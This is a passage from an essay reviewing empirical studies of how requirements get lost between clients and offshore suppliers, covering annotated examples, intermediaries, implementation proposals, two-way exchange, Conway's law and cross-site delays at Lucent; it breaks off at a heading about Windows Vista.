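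To simulate a crash, an engineer turns design drawings into a mesh, a model that divides the car's surfaces into small triangles or rectangles. Smaller shapes give more precise results but take longer to compute. An experienced engineer who sees a fine mesh at the front and a coarse one at the back can tell that the model is for a frontal crash, although nobody wrote that in the file. Leonardi and Bailey call this implicit knowledge. Unlike fully tacit knowledge, it could be stated, but nobody has done so.

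The researchers spent 10.5 months observing engineers at the three sites and interviewed 65 people. They then surveyed every engineer in Mexico and the United States who had sent work to India, and 118 of the 122 replied. They obtained logs that two managers had kept over two years, covering 163 tasks. Few studies of offshore work combine this much observation with records made at the time.

One Indian engineer built half of a truck's fuel system and used the software's mirror function to create the other half, which gave the truck a filler pipe on each side. Most of the Indian engineers came from families without a car. Another engineer returned a frontal-crash model with a very fine mesh in the rear doors. The model was technically sound but would have taken far too long to run, and a coordinator expected to spend three or four hours fixing it. The software's automatic checks could not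 catch mistakes like this.

Leonardi and Bailey describe what these engineers lacked as mainly occupational knowledge, which an experienced car engineer in any country would have, along with some knowledge of the company and its products. The difference matters for AI agents because a model's training could well include the fact that trucks have a filler pipe on one side, but it could not include how one accounts office uses the letter D. The study is therefore better evidence about inexperienced receivers than about client-specific knowledge, although the remedies for the two problems may overlap.

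### Annotated examples in place of a request form

A Mexican engineer said he first handed over work using the standard form, a written statement of requirements, but the jobs always came back with problems. Emails followed by phone calls worked better. He got the best results from a set of slides with pictures of his earlier models and arrows pointing to the features that mattered. Other engineers in Mexico and the coordinators in the United States did much the same.

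A likely reason is that when a form asks people to list what matters, they leave out what seems obvious to them. An old model contains choices that its maker no longer notices. The arrows are needed too, because a beginner cannot tell which choices were deliberate. The clerk could have sent the supplier a call list from an ordinary morning, with a missing customer's name added in the margin and the note "left off, disputed". The note would have revealed the rule about the D's, which the list alone would not.

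The same engineer said the slides took "a hell of a lot of time". Leonardi and Bailey found that the senders could put their knowledge into words but that there was a great deal of it. The senders also had to say what to do about problems that might never come up.

This result is more favorable to fuller specifications than the German study is. If client knowledge is often just unwritten, a client can write it down when the likely mistakes are expensive enough, and examples may be a better format than rules. But if much of it is impossible to state, spending more hours on the specification will not help. Both findings are probably real, since a 30-year-old banking system with forgotten rules is harder to explain than a mesh. Neither study compared annotated examples with a form under controlled conditions.

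### Direct contact in Mexico, coordinators in the United States

The researchers identified five practices that people had developed to make the arrangement work:

- **Defining requirements:** collecting information and preparing the instructions, including the annotated examples.
- **Monitoring progress:** calling or emailing India to see how the work was going.
- **Fixing returns:** inspecting the finished models and correcting mistakes.
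- **Routing tasks:** finding out in a weekly call how busy the Indian centre was, and timing new tasks accordingly.
- **Filtering quality:** comparing returned work with the requirements and sending faulty parts back before the requester saw them.

In Mexico, the engineers dealt directly with their Indian colleagues and did the first three things themselves, but nobody did the other two. In the United States, three coordinators did all five. They were intermediaries between the sender and the receiver, explaining tasks and checking returned work. An American engineer gave a coordinator a brief description and later received a model that the coordinator had already checked.

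The American engineers were much happier with the arrangement. The country an engineer worked in accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings of quality, 49% for speed and 65% for time saved. Across both countries, engineers who spent more time defining requirements, monitoring work and fixing returns gave lower overall ratings, with standardised coefficients of −0.24, −0.24 and −0.33 respectively. An engineer one standard deviation above average in fixing returns therefore gave a rating about a third of a standard deviation lower, on average, with the other two practices held equal. In the task logs, the coefficients were −0.48 for time spent communicating and −0.19 for time spent on rework.

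### Higher ratings without better work

Intermediaries made the engineers' lives easier, but the ratings do not show that using intermediaries improved the Indian centre's work.

The main problem is that the coordinators hid errors from the people who gave the ratings by repairing models before passing them on. The American engineers rarely saw a model as it came from India, whereas the Mexican engineers saw every mistake, so the same model could have earned a high rating in one country and a low one in the other. The coordinators had previously represented Indian consulting firms and had needed to win the engineers over, and they still felt they had failed if an engineer was unhappy with the work. Their repairs helped the engineers, but a high rating could reflect either good explanations or good repairs.

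The ratings also left out the coordinators' time. The survey asked whether sending a task saved the engineer more time than explaining it took, and an engineer with a coordinator could easily say yes. Leonardi and Bailey had no cost data, so they could not say whether the coordinators were worth their salaries. They also had too few responses to analyse each country separately. The American engineers did less fixing and gave higher ratings, so any other difference between the countries could have produced some of the same negative coefficients.

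The coordinators look worse in the logs than in the survey. When engineers rated individual tasks, the country accounted for only 15% of the variation in the ratings. There was no significant difference in how far the work overran the sender's estimate, a measure that depends less on impressions of quality.

The tasks were also of very different sizes. Mexican engineers expected a task to take 125.6 hours on average, and American engineers 49.7. The study gives the time spent on communication and rework only as averages for both countries together, 4.50 and 5.46 hours per task. But the gap between the countries can be worked out from the published analysis of variance. If two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tasks have averages that differ by $d$, the sum of squares between the groups is

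$$SS = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,d^2.$$

With 59 Mexican and 104 American tasks, the sums of squares of 269.25 for communication and 272.20 for rework both give a $d$ of about 2.7 hours. The Mexican engineers therefore spent about 13.4 hours per task on communication and rework combined, and the American engineers about 8.0. That is about 11% of the expected task size in Mexico and 16% in the United States, before adding the coordinators' hours.

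This does not prove that direct contact was more efficient, because handing over any task takes some fixed effort, which makes small tasks look less efficient. But the Mexican engineers' annoyance is a poor guide to how efficient the arrangement was.

The Indian engineers preferred direct contact with the senders. A coordinator from a different specialism might have to pass a question about crash modelling on to someone else and then relay the answer. Leonardi and Bailey call the coordinators "knowledge blockers" for this reason. The Indian engineers also believed that working directly with the senders got them larger and more interesting tasks. The difference in task size fits this belief, although the Mexican centre may have had larger tasks to send. The researchers sensibly suggest starting with direct contact, while the receivers are still learning, and bringing in coordinators later,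 but they did not observe any site making that change.

### Teaching suppliers the client's business

If missing knowledge is the problem, a supplier's engineers should do better work once they have learned the client's business. In *A steep learning curve*, Williams describes his survey of 140 software engineers in India who worked for Western clients, published in 2010. Engineers who had received formal training about the client felt that they understood it better. This was true whether or not they had ever worked at the client's site, though the association was slightly stronger for those who had.

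Williams found that close contact with the client, measured by past work together and how often they communicated, was associated with better understanding only among engineers who had already spent time on site. He still recommends building such contact remotely for engineers who will never get a placement, but his results give that advice little support. Perhaps an engineer who has seen the client's office gets more out of a short phone call, or perhaps suppliers send their best people abroad. The survey also measured how well engineers thought they understood the client, and engineers who don't know what they are missing may feel well informed.

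Supplier engineers may learn more from doing real work than from presentations. *Learning Software Maintenance Tasks in Offshoring Projects* (Krancher and Dibbern, 2012) compares several cases in which supplier engineers were taking over the maintenance of a client's software. The engineers learned most from tasks such as real maintenance requests, as long as these were demanding but not overwhelming. How demanding a task was depended partly on how precisely it was specified and on the on-site coordinator's expertise. So an intermediary's knowledge of the work matters here too, as it did in the Indian crash engineers' complaint.

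Overloading the learners can also damage the relationship. *Managing knowledge transfer in software maintenance outsourcing* (2014) describes a vicious circle in which overwhelmed engineers learn little, and the client's experts decide that they lack ability and help them less, which makes the next task harder. There is a hint of this in the carmaker's Mexican centre, where one engineer wondered whether to send a task at all if he would have to fix it afterwards. Suggested remedies include choosing supplier staff with related experience and keeping the client's experts around for longer.

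In a dissertation on the same kind of work, Krancher (2013) concludes that clients should rely on people more than on documents when the software is at least moderately specific and complex. This directly challenges the case for fuller specifications, though documents may do well enough for simpler or more standard software. *Knowledge transfer and utilization in IT outsourcing partnerships*, a survey of 146 partnerships in Singapore, found that knowledge transfer depended on how far the knowledge could be written down. It also depended on the client's motivation and the supplier's willingness, so a good document could still fail if nobody made an effort with it.

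### Access to the thing itself

Some knowledge comes from handling the object that the work is about. In *Offshoring digital work, but not physical output*, Meyer, Pierce and colleagues (2015) point out that offshoring cuts people off from objects as well as from one another, although researchers usually worry about the separation between people. Their study covers automotive engineering and graphic design, where people work on digital files but the result is a physical thing. The truck with two filler pipes is an extreme example of the problem. Walking round a parked truck would probably have prevented the mistake without anyone having to write a rule about filler pipes.

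With business software, a developer can inspect the client's records instead of a truck. A developer who looked through the rental company's real invoices might have noticed the D's and asked what they meant. One who worked only from the specification and made-up test data would not have seen them. Real records can therefore show the supplier details that a longer specification would leave out, because the client does not have to know in advance which ones are important. This helps only if the developer finds the detail odd enough to ask about, and privacy rules may prevent the client from sharing the records at all.

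A different response is to change the work so that the supplier needs less of the client's knowledge. Oshri, Henfridsson and Kotlarsky challenge the assumption that a supplier must interpret work by the client's conventions, and examine how digital technology can present it in another form that the supplier can interpret. In the accounts office, this could mean replacing the D with a field labelled "disputed, do not call". Somebody would still have to discover what the D meant, but the office would need to explain it only once, and the explanation would remain in the records when a developer left.

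## The case that understanding needs two-way exchange

Fuller specifications and better teaching both move knowledge from the client to the supplier. Other researchers think knowledge also has to move from the supplier to the client. They argue that clients often find out what they want by seeing how the supplier has understood their requirements, so even a well-written one-way document cannot be enough.

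If the supplier had emailed the accounts office a sample list before building the late-customers report, the clerk would have seen a customer who had paid half an invoice. She would have wanted to phone him, then wondered whether he could still rent on credit, and might have noticed that she was using "late" in two senses. She might also have seen a customer she had stopped calling and remembered the letter D. She would not have had to think of either problem in advance.

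The weaker claim is that two-way exchange is an easy way to find gaps that a more careful writer could have filled. The stronger claim is that some requirements are objections to a particular design, so nobody can write them down until that design exists. If the stronger claim is true, no amount of extra effort by the writer will make a specification complete.

### A two-hour meeting after 64 hours of analysis

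Fricker and Glinz (2010), in *Comparison of Requirements Hand-Off, Analysis, and Negotiation*, followed one set of requirements from the man who wrote them to the man who had to design the software. The writer, a product manager with more than 20 years' experience at a global power technology company, wanted a system for managing software licences. Over half a year, he had put about a month's work into 51 requirements and agreed them with the people affected. An experienced requirements engineer ensured they were of high quality, and they came with a glossary and a description of the business process. Gilb would probably have found defects in them, but most suppliers receive much less.

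The receiver, whom the researchers call the architect, was a student with six months' experience in software engineering. In a one-hour handoff meeting, the manager explained the product's purpose and walked him through every requirement. The architect asked two questions and felt he could not absorb so much at once. He then spent 64 hours over 17 working days designing the system alone.

At the end of that time he wrote four implementation proposals, short documents in which a supplier says what it intends to build, for which requirements and on which assumptions. He and the manager discussed them in a two-hour meeting, using slides, printouts and paper sketches. The architect then spent four hours writing up what they had agreed.

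| Step | Architect's hours | Architect's rating of his ability to build an acceptable product | Requirements used in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff meeting | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Analysis alone | 64 | 55% | 31% |
| Negotiation meeting | 2 | 65% | 76% |
| Writing up | 4 | 70% | 76% |

On the rating scale, 0% meant no knowledge, 60% meant able to develop the solution, and 100% meant perfect understanding. The architect therefore got past "able" only in the second meeting. The last column is a measure of coverage:

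$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{known requirements that justify some part of the design}}{\text{all known requirements}}.$$

Fricker and Glinz report coverage for feature-level requirements, their term for product goals that sit below the company's business aims and above detailed descriptions of use. Coverage does not depend on anyone's opinion of how well they understand the work, although somebody still has to decide which requirement justifies which part of the design.

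The second meeting added 35 requirements to the original 51, and the manager did not change or withdraw any of the originals. The architect changed 7 of the 126 design decisions in his proposals and added 35 more. One proposal, which the architect had justified partly with assumptions, described a simple program that customer support staff would use to request keys to unlock a product. When the two men discussed it, they discovered that the interface had to be customisable, and this new requirement replaced the assumptions.

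According to Fricker and Glinz, the new requirements explained why the proposed design conflicted with what the manager intended. This supports the bolder claim, because he was reacting to a design that had not existed when he wrote the specification. But he may have known some of these requirements all along and left them out, in which case a checklist might have caught them. The researchers did not track how his understanding changed, so they could not separate the requirements he had forgotten to write down from those he had just worked out.

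### How much of the gain came from the meeting

The rise in coverage from 31% to 76% somewhat overstates the meeting's effect. Those percentages match the study's totals across all levels of requirement, which were 16 of 51 before the meeting and 65 of 86 after it. These totals are possible only if all 35 new requirements came with a piece of design already attached, so adding them raised coverage automatically. Among the original 51, coverage still nearly doubled after the two-hour meeting, from 16 (31%) to 30 (59%).

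The architect's rating has a different problem. He said he became confident because the manager accepted most of his design. That approval is a good reason to expect an acceptable product, but he could have received it without understanding the requirements any better. His earlier rating is more worrying, because he put himself at 55%, just short of "able", before the meeting, when his design used less than a third of the requirements. A supplier working alone can apparently feel almost ready after missing most of the client's requirements.

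Nobody in the study received a longer specification or extra time instead of the meeting. At the architect's average pace working alone, two more hours would have raised his rating by about one percentage point, whereas the meeting raised it by ten. But the meeting depended on the 64 hours before it. In the first meeting, he had known too little to ask more than two questions. The result therefore supports talking once the supplier has something to show, but it doesn't suggest that a longer first meeting would have worked as well.

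The study involved one manager and one student in the same room, with no offshore supplier, contract or argument about budgets. The researchers did not follow the project far enough to see whether users accepted the software. They argue that choosing a student made their result conservative, because an experienced architect would have pushed the manager harder. But that choice could just as easily have exaggerated the result, since an experienced architect would have got more out of the written requirements. The student said that knowing the field would have let him participate more actively in the first meeting.

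The manager later negotiated with two experienced teams. He then modified and deleted requirements as well as adding them, which reduced development costs and made better use of the teams' abilities. So experience did not make exchange unnecessary, though the study has no counts for those negotiations.

### What goes into an implementation proposal

Fricker, Gorschek and Myllyperkiö (2007) had described the method, which they call handshaking, three years earlier in *Handshaking between Software Projects and Stakeholders Using Implementation Proposals*. The client sends requirements, the supplier answers with proposals, and the two sides adjust both until they match. Each proposal covers one theme, such as a feature or a part of the system, so the client and supplier can discuss the risky themes and skip the routine ones.

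The table shows the parts of a proposal that support negotiation, with invented entries for the late-customers report. A full proposal can also list the affected parts of the system, the activities needed and the estimated effort.

| Part | What the supplier writes | Late-customers report |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The theme | Daily list of late customers |
| Requirements | What the design is meant to satisfy | List invoices unpaid after 30 days; leave out debts under $50 |
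| Design | What it intends to build | A program that reads dates and amounts each night and prints names |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the design to make sense | The 30 days run from the invoice date |
| Impact | Advantages, limits and risks for the client | Payments that arrive in the morning will not show until the next day |
| Dismissed alternatives | Other designs, and why it rejected them | A live screen, because it would take longer to build |
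| Open issues | What the client has to decide or supply | Does a half-paid invoice count as unpaid? |

The manager could correct the invoice date in a minute. If the team lead had forgotten the $50 limit, the manager could have noticed that it was missing from the second row. The letter D would probably still get lost, because a supplier can list only the assumptions it knows it has made.

A real case shows why the design needs to be in the document. A product manager required support for Cyrillic text because the company was interested in the Asian market. The development team proposed building part of a planned tool for configuring the user interface. The manager, who had never stated reliability as a requirement, thought this would make the product less reliable and damage the company's reputation for quality. The team then postponed the tool and proposed Unicode fonts, which cover many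 alphabets, and he accepted.

Adding "the product must be reliable" to the specification would probably not have helped, because the team had no reason to think its design was unreliable. The manager would have had to write "do not use the configuration tool for Cyrillic text", and he could not have known that anyone would suggest it. This is a small example of the bolder claim. The exchange also gave the team a reason it could apply to its next design.

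### Ten projects in industry

Ten projects used the method at ABB, which makes power and automation equipment, and Danaher Motion Särö, a Swedish maker of navigation and control equipment for automated vehicles. Seven projects each had a single site, and three involved development sites in Europe and Asia. The ten projects lasted from three months to two years and had from four to more than 50 engineers. In each company, product management played the client and the company's own developers played the supplier, so the results provide little evidence about an outside supplier's willingness to question a paying client.

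Projects had ten themes on average. Agreeing on one proposal took between 3 and 50 person-days, spread over a week to five months. Even at 3 person-days each, ten proposals take 30 person-days, which is too much for the late-customers report but little for a two-year project with 50 engineers.

The practitioners estimated that better requirements had lowered the cost of defects by about 40%, but nobody ran the same projects without the method for comparison. Two of the method's developers also introduced it and conducted the interviews, which may have made the answers more favorable.

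Five of the projects kept comparable records. Four covered at least 67% of their scope with proposals and missed their deadlines by no more than 12%. The fifth covered 13% and missed its deadline by 57%. The correlation between coverage and keeping to the deadline was 0.95, but it depends almost entirely on the fifth project. A team might also skip the proposals because it is already late.

The more persuasive evidence came when people stopped making the effort. By the fourth round of projects, teams were writing fewer and thinner proposals, and product managers were reviewing them less carefully. Misunderstandings, defects and missed deadlines came back, and in the sixth round the organisation took steps to reverse the decline. The teams said success had made them overconfident, but they had also begun to cram more features into each project, which alone could have caused some of the missed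 deadlines.

In the distributed projects, an architect worked out proposals with the subteam leaders and then took them to product management, going back and forth as needed. This exposed design errors that the teams would otherwise have found only when they put the parts together. But it also placed another person between the client and many of the developers, which has both advantages and drawbacks.

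Handshaking also did not improve badly written requirements. Teams repeatedly produced acceptable designs from requirements that outsiders, even experts in the field, struggled to understand. The agreement depended partly on what the people in the meeting remembered. That is a serious weakness offshore, where suppliers' engineers may leave halfway through a project.

### Giving, demanding and breaking sense

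In *Cocreating Understanding and Value in Distributed Work*, Vlaar, van Fenema and Tiwari (2008) describe what people do in such exchanges. They studied a software project at one of India's largest offshore suppliers, with some team members on site and others offshore. The two groups differed in knowledge and experience, and the tasks could be complex, unstable, ambiguous or new. The researchers argue that these conditions led team members to act in three ways that made a shared and usable understanding more likely.

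Sensegiving is explaining something so that another person will see it as you do. Sensedemanding is asking questions and checking your own interpretation against someone else's. Sensebreaking is rejecting or disrupting an interpretation that someone holds. In *The social forming of professionals' adaptive performance*, a study of a Dutch intensive care unit, Kaffka, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2024) divide sensebreaking into outright rejection, drawing attention to something else, and challenging an underlying assumption.

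The writer of a specification can use it to give sense but not to demand it, and can use it to break the supplier's interpretation only by predicting the mistake. The manager gives sense when she explains that the 30 days start on the due date, and the team lead demands it when she asks whether a half-paid invoice is unpaid. The team lead might also say, "If he is late, your other rule stops him renting. Do you want that?" Here the supplier breaks the clerk's belief that "late" means one thing.

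Vlaar and colleagues found that giving and demanding sense helped people create new understandings, especially when they also broke sense. Breaking sense probably matters most when the client has not decided what they want, because somebody may first have to show them that there is a decision to make.

The study covers one project and proposes a theory, so it does not test whether sensebreaking reduces rework. The people it studied also all worked for the supplier, and it is easier to tell a colleague that he has misunderstood than to tell a client that her request makes no sense.

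### When the document ends the conversation

Writing requirements in more detail may even reduce exchange. For *Requirements Are Slipping Through the Gaps*, Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2011) interviewed nine people at a company of about 5,000 employees that makes software-based products for a global market. A major release there involved 700 to 1,000 detailed requirements and more than 20 development teams. The researchers were surprised to find that a detailed initial specification could widen communication gaps, because people assumed they had nothing more to discuss.

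The interviewees traced the gaps to the size of the company and its products, poor understanding of one another's roles, staff changes between phases, and the lack of a clear common goal. The worst moment was the move from design to programming, when new people took over who knew little about the requirements. From then on, the teams more or less ignored the requirements. One requirements manager said that unless he kept checking, the developers often built something different. Testers then reported errors based on the old specification, and developers rejected the reports because they had changed the software on purpose.

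The five points of loss from the clerk's example are easy to recognise here, especially the handoff between one employee and the next. But the study covered a single company that sold to a mass market and had no offshore supplier. One of the researchers had worked there, and the research team had listed likely causes before the interviews. However, they asked open questions first, and later presented their results to seven other employees, most of whom agreed with almost all of the results. Three of the nine interviewees only partly agreed that communication was a problem, because some teams talked to each other closely and others did not. Comparing rework between those teams would have been valuable.

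Vidolov and Kelly (2009), in *Distributed Communication as Collective Socio-material Sensemaking in Global Software Work*, come closer to such a comparison, and they study a real offshore relationship. They followed an Irish start-up that sold technology for recovering lost phones and laptops. Over eight months, an Indian supplier used the same Indian developers on two projects for the start-up. Both companies considered the first project a success, but the second ended in a commercial dispute.

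In the first project, the client's manager and the supplier's project manager held four conference calls in the first week. The client sent documents, the supplier asked about them, and the two sides recorded in minutes what they had agreed. In the second project, the client's manager moved on to other work. The senior developer who replaced him mostly exchanged long emails with the supplier's project manager.

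| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Conference calls | 9 | 2 |
| Documents exchanged | 38 | 13 |
| Minutes of meetings exchanged | 9 | 3 |

The successful project had more calls but also almost three times as many documents, so the calls did not replace written documentation. The client's manager said he saw documentation as a starting point. In the second project, the supplier treated the documentation as complete, and the supplier's project manager later admitted that his team might have started programming before properly understanding the specification.

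Vidolov and Kelly had access to more than 500 emails, so they did not have to rely on what people remembered after the dispute. They still can't isolate the effect of the calls. The client had also lost its most involved manager, and the two companies later disagreed about whether anyone on the client's side had been managing the project. They were also arguing about money, and trouble on a project can reduce communication as well as result from a lack of it. Still, the client and the supplier's developers stayed the same, which removes many of the differences that usually spoil comparisons between projects.

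### Substitutes for the customer

Two-way exchange may achieve little if developers talk to the wrong people. In *An insight into the interplay between culture, conflict and distance*, Damian and Zowghi (2002) studied two organisations with headquarters in the United States and developers in Australia. The researchers spent seven months at one and five weeks interviewing people at the other. In both, the developers dealt with a group of managers or project staff who spoke for the software's future users, which the researchers call a "surrogate customer". These groups could not give enough detail about the requirements or how customers worked.

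At the second organisation, the developers wrote a specification to show what they had understood and sent it to the customers through the American project office. This was formally a two-way exchange, but after almost two years of long reviews and tens of versions, nobody was confident that the two sides were getting closer. Then the customers visited the Australian site for a week. People there said the visit gave them an understanding of the requirements that they had not gained from all the versions.

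The week of talking might have achieved much less at the start of the project. By the time of the visit, the developers knew the system well and had two years of unanswered questions, just as Fricker and Glinz's architect had 64 hours of design behind him. The visit therefore doesn't show that one week of talking achieves as much as two years of writing. The project also had problems that no document could have solved. The Australians expected the project office to clarify the requirements, while the project office thought its job had ended with the contract, and neither group took responsibility for them.

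Both organisations were also arranging work within one company, and the judgement about the visit comes from interviews. But Damian and Zowghi describe a failure that is easy to miss in studies that only count meetings. The organisations met regularly, but often without the people who knew the answers.

### Short iterations and demonstrations

A supplier can also show its understanding by building a small part of the software and demonstrating it. Agile methods make this routine. The team works in short cycles, often two weeks long, and the client comments on working software at the end of each one. With two-week cycles, the late-customers project would lose two weeks instead of six to a misunderstanding that was there from the first day.

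People can notice problems in working software that they would miss in a proposal. The clerk might read "ignores the comment field" without objecting, then object as soon as she sees a disputed customer's name. But the demonstration has to use real records, the clerk has to be there to see it, and somebody has to build the software first. The Cyrillic team, by contrast, changed its plan before writing the part that the manager disliked.

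In *Show 'n' Tell*, a column on offshore requirements, Berlow (2008) points out that offshore developers learn a client's business while programming. She warns that even well-written requirements may not be enough for them to understand what to build. If she is right, the early parts of the software will contain the most misunderstandings, so it makes sense to show those parts to the client soon.

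There is less evidence that this works over a distance than its popularity suggests. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier research which found that communication remained difficult in global projects that used agile practices. This is not surprising, because a demonstration every two weeks gives people a regular occasion to talk, but they still have to find a time when both sides are awake, and someone has to answer the questions that come up in between. The ten industrial projects offer mild support for short cycles. Their teams found it harder to commit to a design in long projects, and in shorter ones they could postpone a question until they had learned more from development or use.

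### The cost of talking across time zones

The obvious objection is that companies went offshore to save money, and exchange uses up expensive time. With $p_i$ again the probability of contingency $i$ and $r_i$ the cost of putting it right, let $C$ be the cost of one exchange, including preparation, and $q_i$ the chance that the exchange brings contingency $i$ to light in time. The exchange is worthwhile when

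$$C < \sum_i q_i p_i r_i.$$

A writer pays for each contingency separately, whereas one exchange covers everything that comes up, including things that neither side had thought of.

The negotiation meeting in Fricker and Glinz's study took four person-hours and produced 35 requirements. If only one in ten of these would have caused rework without the meeting, the meeting saves time overall as long as each piece of rework would have taken more than about 1.1 hours. Counting the architect's 64 hours of analysis and four hours of writing up as part of the exchange raises this threshold to about 21 hours. A fair threshold is somewhere in between, because he would have had to do much of the design work anyway.

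Preventing requirements errors may avoid a lot of rework. *Research Review*, a survey of research on distributed requirements work and agile methods, repeats older estimates that rework takes 30 to 50% of development costs and that requirements errors cause 70 to 85% of rework. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that requirements errors account for 21% to 43% of development costs. However, the estimates date from 1988 and 1997, so they are too old to use for budgeting.

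Distance makes $C$ larger. American and Australian staff had so little overlap in their working days that they relied on email, and Damian and Zowghi report that a small question could take days to settle. Every live meeting was too early or too late for somebody. The calls had their own troubles. People muted their telephones to talk among themselves, and lost track of the discussion because the page numbers in their printed copies did not match. In the second Irish project, the supplier's chief executive said that every email cost a day, because the client's developer answered only at the end of his afternoon. (Delay between sites also has consequences for how to divide the work.)

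But useful exchange doesn't have to take long. The product manager and the architect spent only three hours together, about 4% of each man's effort. A proposal also lets the supplier ask many questions at once. Twelve questions would take twelve working days if asked one after another, at a day each, but might take two if sent in one document. If an answer leads to new questions, a short call can deal with them.

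Exchange also does not always require travel. The Irish client and its Indian supplier met in person only twice in eight months, both times to discuss commercial matters, and still completed a successful project. Ireland is only about five hours behind India, so their working days overlapped. The method might be harder to copy between Sydney and New York. One manager in Damian and Zowghi's study thought that a three-day conference for everyone involved would save months of fortnightly calls, and for a large project, paying the air fares could be cheaper.

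Getting the client's attention may be harder than finding a convenient time to meet. Proposals and demonstrations are useless if nobody with authority and knowledge responds to them. When the second Irish project began to fail, the supplier asked the client's former manager to step in, but he was busy elsewhere. He had already told his developer to stop bothering with the supplier's messages by the time the supplier's chief executive complained that they were going unanswered.

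## The case for dividing the work so that less must be explained

Longer documents, better teaching and more conversation all help the client and supplier exchange more information. Dividing the work so that they need to exchange less can also reduce requirements loss. If a system is divided into parts with clear boundaries, each team can build its part while knowing little about the others.

The work on the late-customers report could be split between two teams. One would write the program that decides who is late, and the other would write the program that delivers the list to the clerk each morning. The teams would agree that the first program passes the second a table with a name, an amount and a due date for each customer. Software engineers call such an agreement an interface and the parts modules. The delivery team would not need to know about disputed invoices, so the accounts office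 would have to explain the letter D to only one team.

The saving grows with the size of the project. Among $n$ people, $n(n-1)/2$ pairs might need to talk, which is 66 pairs for 12 people. If the 12 form three teams of four, and only one representative from each team talks to the other teams' representatives, the number of pairs falls to 21, with six inside each team and three between representatives. But this works only if the representatives' agreements cover everything one team's work requires of another's.

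### Conway's law

In 1968 Melvin Conway observed that the structure of a system mirrors the structure of the organisation that designed it, which is now known as Conway's law. Two parts of a program fit together only if their builders agree on how, so the connections in the software tend to follow the connections between the people who build it. If the rental company gave its invoice software to one supplier and its rental software to another, the two programs would probably define a late customer differently.

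A few years later David Parnas defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". On this view, dividing a program also divides the labour. Parnas thought a good design lets people make decisions about each module independently. Together the two ideas suggest that offshore managers should split the software between sites at the point where its parts depend least on each other.

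### What the interface documents left out

Herbsleb and Grinter (1999), in *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, examined a project that had followed much of this advice. Both worked at Bell Laboratories, part of Lucent, and the project was a telephone network product that a Lucent department was building in Britain and Germany. Each site built its own components. The researchers first interviewed ten managers and technical leads about working across sites. Several said that integration, assembling the product from its components, was particularly difficult, so the researchers held eight more interviews about it.

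The interface documents showed which messages the components would exchange and in what order, but left out many details, such as message types, what a component would send back and how fast it had to be. Developers filled these gaps with their own assumptions. They also wrote simulators, programs that stood in for the other team's components during testing. A developer who had misunderstood the other component could build the same misunderstanding into the simulator, and the tests would still pass.

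Some developers saw a conflict coming, contacted their counterparts and settled the details informally, usually without writing down what they agreed. One developer had agreed with another team that, to save time, its component would check all data before sending it to his. The testers didn't know this, so they fed his component bad data and filed a series of bug reports when it failed.

Better interface documents would have helped the department in some cases. Documentation for one of the technologies underneath the product omitted a detail about the files that describe how to use it, and the developers took weeks to find the problem, which one more sentence would have prevented. But Herbsleb and Grinter doubt that more careful writing could have replaced the informal agreements, because developers often based them on things they had learned while designing their components. Fricker and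 Glinz found much the same with requirements.

### Why putting the parts together was the hardest stage

Separation had made the early work easier. Each site kept its own system for recording code changes, so its developers could update their local version quickly. But at integration, having two systems meant that both sites could find the same fault and fix it separately, which usually created new bugs. A version that worked at one site would not compile at the other. The 40-step plan for assembling the product assumed that components would be ready on certain dates, and when they were not, the developers changed the plan every week.

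Distance then made each mismatch slow to fix. In one case the documentation told testers to leave a field blank, and a tester typed the word "blank" into it. The developer at the other site could not reproduce the resulting errors. After several weeks he travelled to see the tester, and they spotted the problem immediately.

Colleagues in one building find many such problems by chance. Two developers, while chatting, discovered that they had contradictory assumptions about which circuit board would carry a certain chip. They settled it in minutes, though neither had known there was anything to ask. The British and German developers had few chances for such conversations. The time difference was only an hour, but because their lunch breaks and working hours also differed, they lost three or four hours of shared time a day. One developer estimated that people at one site could settle a small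 change within an hour, but that with two sites involved, a trivial change took a day and anything more took several.

Herbsleb and Grinter still recommend dividing the work along the lines of a modular design, but they call good design "by itself insufficient". A design specifies what each team will build. Teams also need to learn from one another when a component will be ready, which steps are already done, and who can answer a question about it. Designs also change, and Conway had pointed out that people's need to communicate depends on the design at the time, so a boundary that made sense in the first month may be in the wrong place by the sixth. Herbsleb and Grinter therefore advise companies to split only products that they understand well and whose interfaces are likely to stay stable.

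A modular design with better interfaces might have needed less repair. The study cannot rule this out, because it covers only one project, on a new product, and the researchers looked where people had complained. But new products with unsettled interfaces are common in outsourcing, and a client who could specify every interface perfectly in advance would have few problems with requirements anyway.

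### Changes that took two and a half times as long

Herbsleb and Mockus (2003), in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*, measured the delay in two Lucent departments. They used developers' logs of modification requests (requests to add a feature or fix a fault) and counted the days between the first and last code changes for each one.

| | Department A | Department B |
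|---|---|---|
| Sites | Britain, Germany, India | United States, Ireland |
| Requests analysed | 2,227 | 4,974 |
| Average time, one site | 5 days | 7 days |
| Average time, several sites | 12.7 days | 18 days |
| Share of requests involving several sites | 12%, rising to 23% | 24% to 45% |

In both departments, requests that involved several sites took about two and a half times as long as those handled at one site. The researchers finished analysing Department A before they started on the data from Department B, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing.

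The researchers then looked for the cause of the delay. Requests that crossed sites involved more people, and requests with more people took longer. The cross-site requests were not larger and did not affect more modules. When the researchers controlled for the number of people, the number of sites had no significant effect. The pattern was the same when they excluded requests with only one developer, which can't be split between sites.

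Distance can still cause delay if splitting a task brings in more people, who then slow the work. Herbsleb and Mockus suggest that a developer who can't find the right expert at another site recruits several people who each have part of the expertise. This fits their survey of Department A, in which respondents dealt with 16 people a week at their own site and about five elsewhere. But they call their explanations speculative. A request that needs several kinds of expertise might also involve more people and more sites without either causing the other.

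Delay probably contributes to requirements loss, though it is a separate problem. A developer who expects to wait two days for an answer has a good reason to guess instead. Respondents waited an average of 2.4 days for information or a decision from another site, compared with 0.9 days at their own.

The logs also show that about 84% of the changes in Department A over the whole period stayed within one site, which gives some support for dividing the work. But neither department reduced the share of changes that crossed sites, although both had years to rearrange their work. All the sites belonged to Lucent except one, an Indian contractor in Department A. The study gives no separate results for the contractor, and Herbsleb and Mockus leave open whether outsourced work behaves the same way.

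### Why Windows Vista did not suffer

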